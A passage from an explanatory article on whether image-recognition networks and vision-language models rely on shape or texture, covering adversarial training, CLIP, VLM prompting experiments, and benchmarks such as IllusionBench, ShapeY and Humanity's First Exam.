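Adversarial examples are clear evidence against the original claim. Geirhos told The Register, in *Object-recognition AI*, that his stylised network remained vulnerable to them and that "a shape bias is not a solution to adversarial examples". Training on adversarial examples does, however, make networks favour shape. *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs* (2020) examines this effect and notes that such networks often do worse on real test pictures. In the comparison of 48 networks, the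 ordinary ResNet-50 correctly classified 76.2% of normal photographs and 18.4% under a weak attack. A moderate amount of adversarial training changed these figures to 70.4% and 64.4%. With much more, both fell, to 56.1% and 53.6%. The adversarially trained networks that best withstood attacks had a shape bias of around 50%, so favouring shape more strongly did not help further.

Lu and colleagues' networks had a high shape bias and were more robust than ordinary networks. Under the most severe noise, blur and weather effects, the balanced version was about twice as accurate as an ordinary network, and under a strong adversarial attack its accuracy was 39%, compared with 11%. The researchers attribute this robustness to the use of shape. Contrast increased both shape bias and robustness more than any other ingredient did. But the training pictures were blurred and stripped of weak detail,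 so the network may have learned to cope with poor pictures directly. An experiment like the one with edge maps, which raises shape bias to the same level without blurring the pictures or stripping weak detail from them, could help separate the two explanations.

### Where texture is the right cue

Shape is a good cue for recognising a sofa because people can cover it in any material. In other tasks, the surface defines the class. Farmland, for example, has no characteristic outline, and the satellite-image networks of Burgert and colleagues relied heavily on texture. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* warns that the case for shape bias in object recognition may not apply to medical tasks such as detecting melanoma, a skin cancer. A network trained to ignore texture could miss evidence it needs for a diagnosis.

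Texture can still mislead in these fields. Li and colleagues used Camelyon17, a set of tissue images whose training images come from three hospitals and whose test images come from a fourth. Hospitals stain and prepare their slides differently, so a network can learn surface features specific to its training hospitals. An ordinary classifier's accuracy fell from 95.2% on familiar hospitals to 78.3% on the new one, while a generative classifier trained from scratch fell only from 98.3% to 90.8%. On satellite images from later years, the generative classifier scored 35.8% in the region where it did worst, compared with 27.5% for the ordinary one. The two classifiers had different architectures, so the training objective may not explain all of the improvement. Still, the generative classifier did better on both tasks without any training designed to suppress texture. Li and colleagues think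 this is because it gives more weight to features that agree consistently with the label.

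## Do newer vision models still lean on texture?

Most of the training experiments so far changed how a CNN learns but kept a design from 2015. Developers have since moved to other designs and much larger training sets. The resulting models rely on shape more often than the old CNNs did, usually without being trained specifically to do so, but many still do badly on tests that require recognising a whole shape. The latest models have mostly been tested in other ways, and their errors on those tests often involve size, direction and position.

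### Attention, captions and language models

A CNN can relate distant parts of a picture only after many layers. With 3 by 3 filters and no strides or pooling, it would take 100 layers before one unit could depend on two points 200 pixels apart. A vision transformer can relate them in its first layer. It turns each patch of the picture, usually 14 or 16 pixels wide, into a list of numbers. Attention then computes a weighted average over all the patches for each patch p:

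new(p) = Σ a(p, q) · V(q), summed over all patches q

a(p, q) = exp(Q(p) · K(q) / √d) / Σ exp(Q(p) · K(r) / √d), summed over all patches r

The network uses learned weights to compute Q, K and V from each patch, and d is the length of Q and K. The better Q(p) matches K(q), the more patch q contributes to the result for patch p. A patch on one arm of the sofa could therefore draw mainly on the other arm and take almost nothing from the print between them.

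These formulas don't depend on where the patches are. The network gets their positions from separate position codes. Without these codes, shuffling the patches would not change its averaged output, as in a BagNet. So attention makes it easy to use the arrangement of parts, but training determines whether the network does.

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learned from 400 million pictures with captions instead of ImageNet labels. One network turns picture i into a list of numbers x(i), and another turns caption j into a list t(j). Training raises the probability of matching each picture with its own caption:

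p(i) = exp(cos(x(i), t(i)) / τ) / Σ exp(cos(x(i), t(j)) / τ), summed over all captions j in the batch

Here cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists have the same proportions, and τ is a learned constant. To classify a picture, a program compares it with captions such as "a photo of a sofa" and picks the closest. A caption such as "leopard-print sofa" can name an object and its surface separately, whereas an ImageNet label names only one class.

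A vision-language model (VLM) adds a language model to a vision model so people can ask questions about a picture. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues, 2024) explains that in most VLMs of 2023 and 2024, the picture first passes through a CLIP encoder with fixed weights. A smaller component then converts the encoder's output into a form the language model can process along with the question.

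### Higher scores on the conflict images

Gavrikov and colleagues tested a range of VLMs on the cue-conflict images from Geirhos and colleagues. In one test, the models chose from a lettered list of the 16 categories. In the other, they wrote a short description, and a program matched it to the category closest in meaning. The table also includes Google's ViT-22B, a vision transformer with 22 billion weights.

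| Model | Training | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (2015) | ImageNet labels | 22% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 (2021) | Pictures with captions | about 60% |
| VLMs of 2023–24, choosing from a list | Captioned pictures and text | 53–74% |
| VLMs of 2023–24, writing a description | Captioned pictures and text | mostly 54–73%, with outliers down to 38% |
| ViT-22B (2023) | About 4 billion labelled pictures | 87% |
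| People | | 96% |

ViT-22B had the highest score of any network until the image generators tested by Jaini and colleagues passed it later in 2023. All of these models are now outdated. The VLMs included GPT-4V and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, which their makers have replaced several times, so we can't infer from the table how GPT-6.2 or Gemini 4 would score.

The rise in shape bias since ResNet-50 reflects more shape answers and is not an artefact of the ratio. When VLMs chose from the list, their answers matched the shape or the texture on an average of 78.9% of the images, and their average shape bias was 61.6%. Multiplying the two suggests that they named the shape on nearly half of the images, compared with 11.7% for the ResNet-50 that Hermann and colleagues trained. When the VLMs wrote descriptions, their average shape bias rose slightly, to 63.9%, but they named the shape or the texture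 on only 71.0% of the images, because some descriptions were too general to fit any category. By the same calculation, they named the shape on about 45% of the images.

Much of a VLM's preference for shape or texture seems to come from its image encoder. Gavrikov and colleagues found that only four of eleven VLMs differed significantly in shape bias from their encoders alone, with differences ranging from 9.5 points lower to 7.4 points higher. The language model still affects how the preference appears in the answer. In the models whose probabilities the researchers could inspect, the chosen category usually got nearly all the probability. In one, LLaVA-NeXT 7B, the shape and texture categories were the two most probable answers for only 17.7% of the images.

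Because VLMs take instructions, the researchers also tried to change the preference with prompts. They asked some models to "Identify the primary shape in the image", for example, and asked for the texture in other trials. They also had a language model repeatedly write new prompts, using the scores of earlier ones as feedback. The shape bias of one model, InternVL-Chat 1.1, ranged from 49% to 72% depending on the prompt, while how often it named either the shape or the texture changed little. Prompts asking for texture usually had more effect than prompts asking for shape, which often worked no better than neutral ones.

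The automatic search used the same images as the final score, so it shows that such prompts exist, but they might work less well on other images. Instructions also only partly steer people. In the original study, participants told to ignore the shape and name the texture still had a shape bias of about 70%.

### Shapes hidden in scenes

Style transfer can damage an object's outline. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Hemmat, Davies and colleagues (2024) wanted a test with coherent scenes and clear shapes. For their IllusionBench, they gave an image generator a black-and-white silhouette and a description of a scene, such as a medieval village or an ocean. The generator arranged the contents of the scene to form the silhouette. In a village, for example, the roofs and streets might line up into the outline of an animal. Each house keeps its own shape and texture, so a viewer can find the animal only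 by relating parts across the picture.

The benchmark has three sets, each with 11 kinds of scene. Sixty people checked samples from them.

| Hidden shapes | Pictures | Possible answers | Human accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects | 6,864 | 16 | 95.6% |
| Brand logos | 5,577 | 21 | 97.2% |
| Emoji, in broad categories such as "animal" | 20,064 | 6 | 96.8% |

The researchers asked VLMs to name the shape, the scene or both, and scored the two separately. A model could therefore get full credit for both, unlike in a shape-bias score, where shape and scene compete. Most of the models still named only 10% to 30% of the shapes, and nearly all were better at naming the scene. Guessing would score about 6% on the everyday objects and 17% on the emoji categories, so some of these scores were close to chance. GPT-4o and Gemini did better than the open models on most of the sets.

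Hemmat and colleagues warn against comparing the human and model scores directly, because the people had seen worked examples. But giving other VLMs up to eight worked examples did not reliably help them. They often still named the scene when asked about the shape.

An experiment with CLIP gives a better idea of the cause. The researchers trained it to name the everyday objects in five kinds of scene, including clouds and forests, then tested it on six other kinds with new silhouettes. Every possible answer was a shape, so CLIP could not name the scene instead. Adjusting only the wording of the captions gave 13.6% accuracy, training a linear classifier on CLIP's output gave 22.4%, and retraining all of CLIP's weights gave 73.0%. CLIP could therefore learn to find the shapes, but its original training had evidently not required it to.

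These results also suggest that CLIP's 60% shape bias may overstate how well it recognizes whole shapes. A model can sometimes give the shape answer on cue-conflict images by using pieces of contour, but this mostly fails on IllusionBench, where the contours within any small area belong to houses or trees. Lu and colleagues' ordinary ResNet-50 found 8.7% of the everyday objects hidden in IllusionBench images, so many VLMs of 2024 were not much better at this task than an old CNN.

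### The same object from another angle

Silhouettes show an object from only one side. In *ShapeY*, Nam, Rios and Mel (2026) tested whether networks respond similarly to different views of the same solid object. They rendered 200 objects in 20 categories, such as airplanes, bunk beds and faucets, each from 341 viewpoints. In all 68,200 pictures, the object is plain grey on a black background, so no surface pattern can help or mislead the network.

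The test involves no labels. A program records the network's response to one picture and finds the picture with the most similar response, measured by cosine similarity. The network succeeds if that picture shows the same object:

max cos(x, y) over the allowed views of the same object > max cos(x, z) over all views of the other objects

The test is difficult because the program excludes the views closest to the original. A view turned by only a few degrees would nearly always be the best match. In the main comparison, the object had to turn by at least 27 degrees both in depth and within the plane of the picture. If the best allowed view of a chair has a similarity of 0.90 and any view of any of the other 199 objects reaches 0.91, the network fails.

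A ResNet-50 with ordinary ImageNet training found the right object 53% of the time. The best of more than 320 networks, DINOv2, reached 62%. A ResNet-50 trained on Stylized-ImageNet reached 27%, despite its high shape bias. Training a network to follow contours when texture is misleading evidently doesn't teach it that two different outlines belong to one solid object, and here it seems to have lowered accuracy.

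Changing the background also caused errors. When the program allowed matches only with pictures on a light background, ResNet-50 chose the wrong object nearly 60% of the time, even with the identical view available.

Some of the errors are minor, since two very similar chairs count as different objects. ResNet-50 still found the right category about 82% of the time. Nam and colleagues say that nearly identical objects account for only a small share of the failures, but they give no human score for comparison. Other errors are more serious, such as matching a train with a pistol. DINOv2 also matched objects with completely different shapes.

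The scores measure how a network's responses are organised, not what information they contain. A linear classifier trained on ResNet-50's responses to the same pictures identified the category 86% of the time. Like responses recorded from category-selective cortex, ResNet-50's responses contain information about shape that comparing distances alone may not reveal.

### Scale, data, language and attention

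CLIP differs from an ordinary ResNet-50 in its architecture, the number and kind of images it was trained on, and its use of captions, so a higher shape bias doesn't show which difference is responsible. Comparisons that hold some of these constant are more informative.

ShapeY helps isolate the effect of attention, because nearly all the networks tested on it learned from the same ImageNet photographs. Plain vision transformers generally did worse than ResNet-50. On the visual anagrams of Doshi and colleagues, a transformer trained on ImageNet labels did slightly better than ResNet-50 but far worse than transformers trained in other ways. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* reports that a newer CNN, ConvNeXtV2, also kept most of its accuracy when texture was suppressed, so a network does not need attention to cope with the loss of texture. Attention may help a network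 use global shape, but it clearly doesn't guarantee that the network will.

Making a network larger has mixed effects when the data stay the same. In ShapeY, plain vision transformers got worse with size, and ConvNeXt improved up to a point and then declined. Two other transformer designs, CaiT and XCiT, improved steadily, but by less than ten percentage points for ten times as many weights. ViT-22B's 87% is therefore probably due in large part to its 4 billion training pictures, though it may have needed its size to benefit from them.

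Enlarging the language part of a VLM doesn't seem to help either. Gavrikov and colleagues tested three versions of LLaVA-NeXT with the same image encoder. With language models of 7, 13 and 34 billion weights, shape bias was 0.2, 2.7 and 3.9 points lower than for the encoder alone. Only the last difference was statistically significant.

Captions appear to encourage vision models to use shape. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) is a small but fairly direct test, comparing image encoders trained with and without guidance from language. It reports that on conflict images made from TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, the standard encoders mostly followed texture, while the language-guided ones shifted markedly towards shape. Gavrikov and colleagues also cite earlier evidence that CLIP's training raises shape bias in transformers but not in CNNs, so the effect of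 language may depend on the architecture.

Vision models can also do well on tests of shape without learning from language. DINOv2 learned from 142 million pictures without captions or labels, and it did best in ShapeY and solved most of the anagrams. Learning without labels cannot be the whole reason, because Nam and colleagues tested ten ResNet-50s that had learned from ImageNet without labels, and all did worse than the one trained with labels. DINOv2 also used a transformer, far more pictures, and a training task that required it to predict both whole images and individual patches. No experiment has yet separated the effects of these differences.

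### What current models get wrong

More recent tests of vision-language models mostly measure how well they recognise shape and texture separately, rather than setting the two against each other. *Shape and Texture Recognition in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) tested whether models from the GPT, Gemini, Llama and Qwen families could match identical shapes shown in different orientations, colours, textures or surroundings. The models did much worse than people, especially on abstract shapes that don't resemble any familiar object. They were nearly as good as people at recognising materials in three-dimensional scenes, but much worse on simple flat textures.

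If these models relied on texture as the old CNNs did, we would expect them to be good at flat textures. The study instead attributes their answers mainly to semantic features, those associated with a familiar kind of thing. A leopard-print sofa should be easy for such a model because it is a familiar product with a name. The original photograph would be a poor test because it has been online with the explanation since 2015.

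A model can also answer from memory without using the picture properly. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, presented at a 2026 vision conference, describes models that give the textbook answer to a classic visual illusion and repeat it even after someone alters the picture to make that answer wrong, a change people notice easily.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models, including ones from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, on 544 questions that people find easy. One question shows a group of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs in front have no steam. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions come in groups of four close variants, and the researchers asked each question several times.

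The best five models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right across repeated tries and all the variants in a group, their average fell to 85.8%. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) attributes the highest of these scores, 92.4%, to GPT-6.2 Astra. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers.

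The result shows that vision remains less dependable than the models' other basic skills. But the 73% isn't the share of pictures that current models misread, because it depends on how many of the questions were visual, and the researchers kept only starting questions that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong. It also doesn't show that texture misled the models, since counting mugs and reading coloured letters don't put shape and texture in conflict.

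*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), another benchmark, comes closer to what Karpathy called scene understanding. It tests what people infer from a scene without much thought. Of 8,573 failed answers, 53% were attributed to visual perception. These errors mostly concerned properties such as scale, geometry, alignment and the direction something faces, rather than object recognition. Another 41% involved things the picture implies without showing, such as an earlier event, and only 5% were errors of logic.

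According to Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 were shown a photograph of a long row of law books and asked whether two more white books would fit. There was enough space, but each model answered three times that there was too little. In another picture, horses pull a plough, and all three models described its taut chains as slack on every attempt. The models presumably recognised the books and the chains, since their answers mention the lack of space and the slackness, but they got the spatial facts wrong. When at least five models failed the same question, a median of 80% of them failed for the same reason, so the errors are unlikely to be random.

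*HumanSightBench* (2026) also reports consistent weaknesses, on 2,876 questions that range from reading text to tracking objects. Its designers checked that people could solve each question before testing models on it, and they caution that a wrong answer doesn't show why the model failed. VLMs in particular can fail a visual test for reasons unrelated to vision. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) found that several small open VLMs nearly always chose the same position in an odd-one-out task, whatever the pictures showed. They scored 35% to 39%, no better than a fixed guess.

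### Thinking longer and looking again

People recognise difficult photographs better when they have more time. Many current models can also take longer, by writing out intermediate steps before they answer. But these steps may all use the same encoded version of the picture, in which case the model reasons for longer without processing the picture again.

Kelly and colleagues found that extra reasoning of this kind produced far smaller gains on visual perception than on text and symbolic questions. If the encoder did not capture which mugs have steam above them, more reasoning cannot recover that detail.

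For small models, reasoning can even do harm. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) reports these accuracies on a task called Visible Floors, in which the answer is a number:

| Model | Answering directly | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 45.6% | 27.0% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 59.2% | 43.4% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 74.0% | 65.8% |

The smallest model's average error also rose from 0.58 to 2.01, so its wrong answers were further off. The loss was smaller for larger models, which may well benefit. This result covers only one task, and small models may simply have trouble with long reasoning.

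Cropping and zooming resemble human eye movements more closely, because they give the encoder new input, and they can help with small details. One CLIP encoder common in VLMs of 2024 takes pictures 336 pixels wide and divides them into patches 14 pixels wide. If a photograph is 4,000 pixels wide and a label sewn onto the sofa is 80 pixels wide, shrinking the photograph to fit the encoder reduces the label to less than 7 pixels, or about half a patch. If the model first crops a region 400 pixels wide around the label, the label is 67 pixels wide in the encoder's input, or nearly five patches. Newer encoders accept larger pictures, but any limit on resolution will still lose small enough details.

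OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, could crop, zoom and rotate pictures while it reasoned. OpenAI reported that it answered 95.7% of the questions in V*, a test about small details in large photographs, where cropping should help most. *Humanity's First Exam* doesn't measure this benefit, because Kelly and colleagues deliberately excluded external tools and multi-step tasks. Reasoning improved scores on it only slightly, but that doesn't imply that a second look at the picture would help as little.

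Cropping cannot correct every visual error, though. The model has to choose the right region, and it may not look again if its first answer has high confidence. Cropping also removes the surroundings, which a viewer needs to judge how things are arranged. The leopard-print sofa fills most of its photograph, so its arms and legs are already large enough to recognise. Zooming in on a leg might help a model correct the label "leopard", but zooming in on the seat would only show the rosettes more clearly.

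Shrinking or blurring an IllusionBench picture, rather than zooming in, helps reveal the larger shape. When the houses in a village form an animal, a close view shows the houses in more detail but not the animal, while shrinking or blurring the picture removes those details and leaves the large outline. This requires no retraining, as in the blurring experiment by Wolff and colleagues. A model that can edit pictures while it reasons could do this unaided if something prompted it to check whether the houses formed a larger shape.
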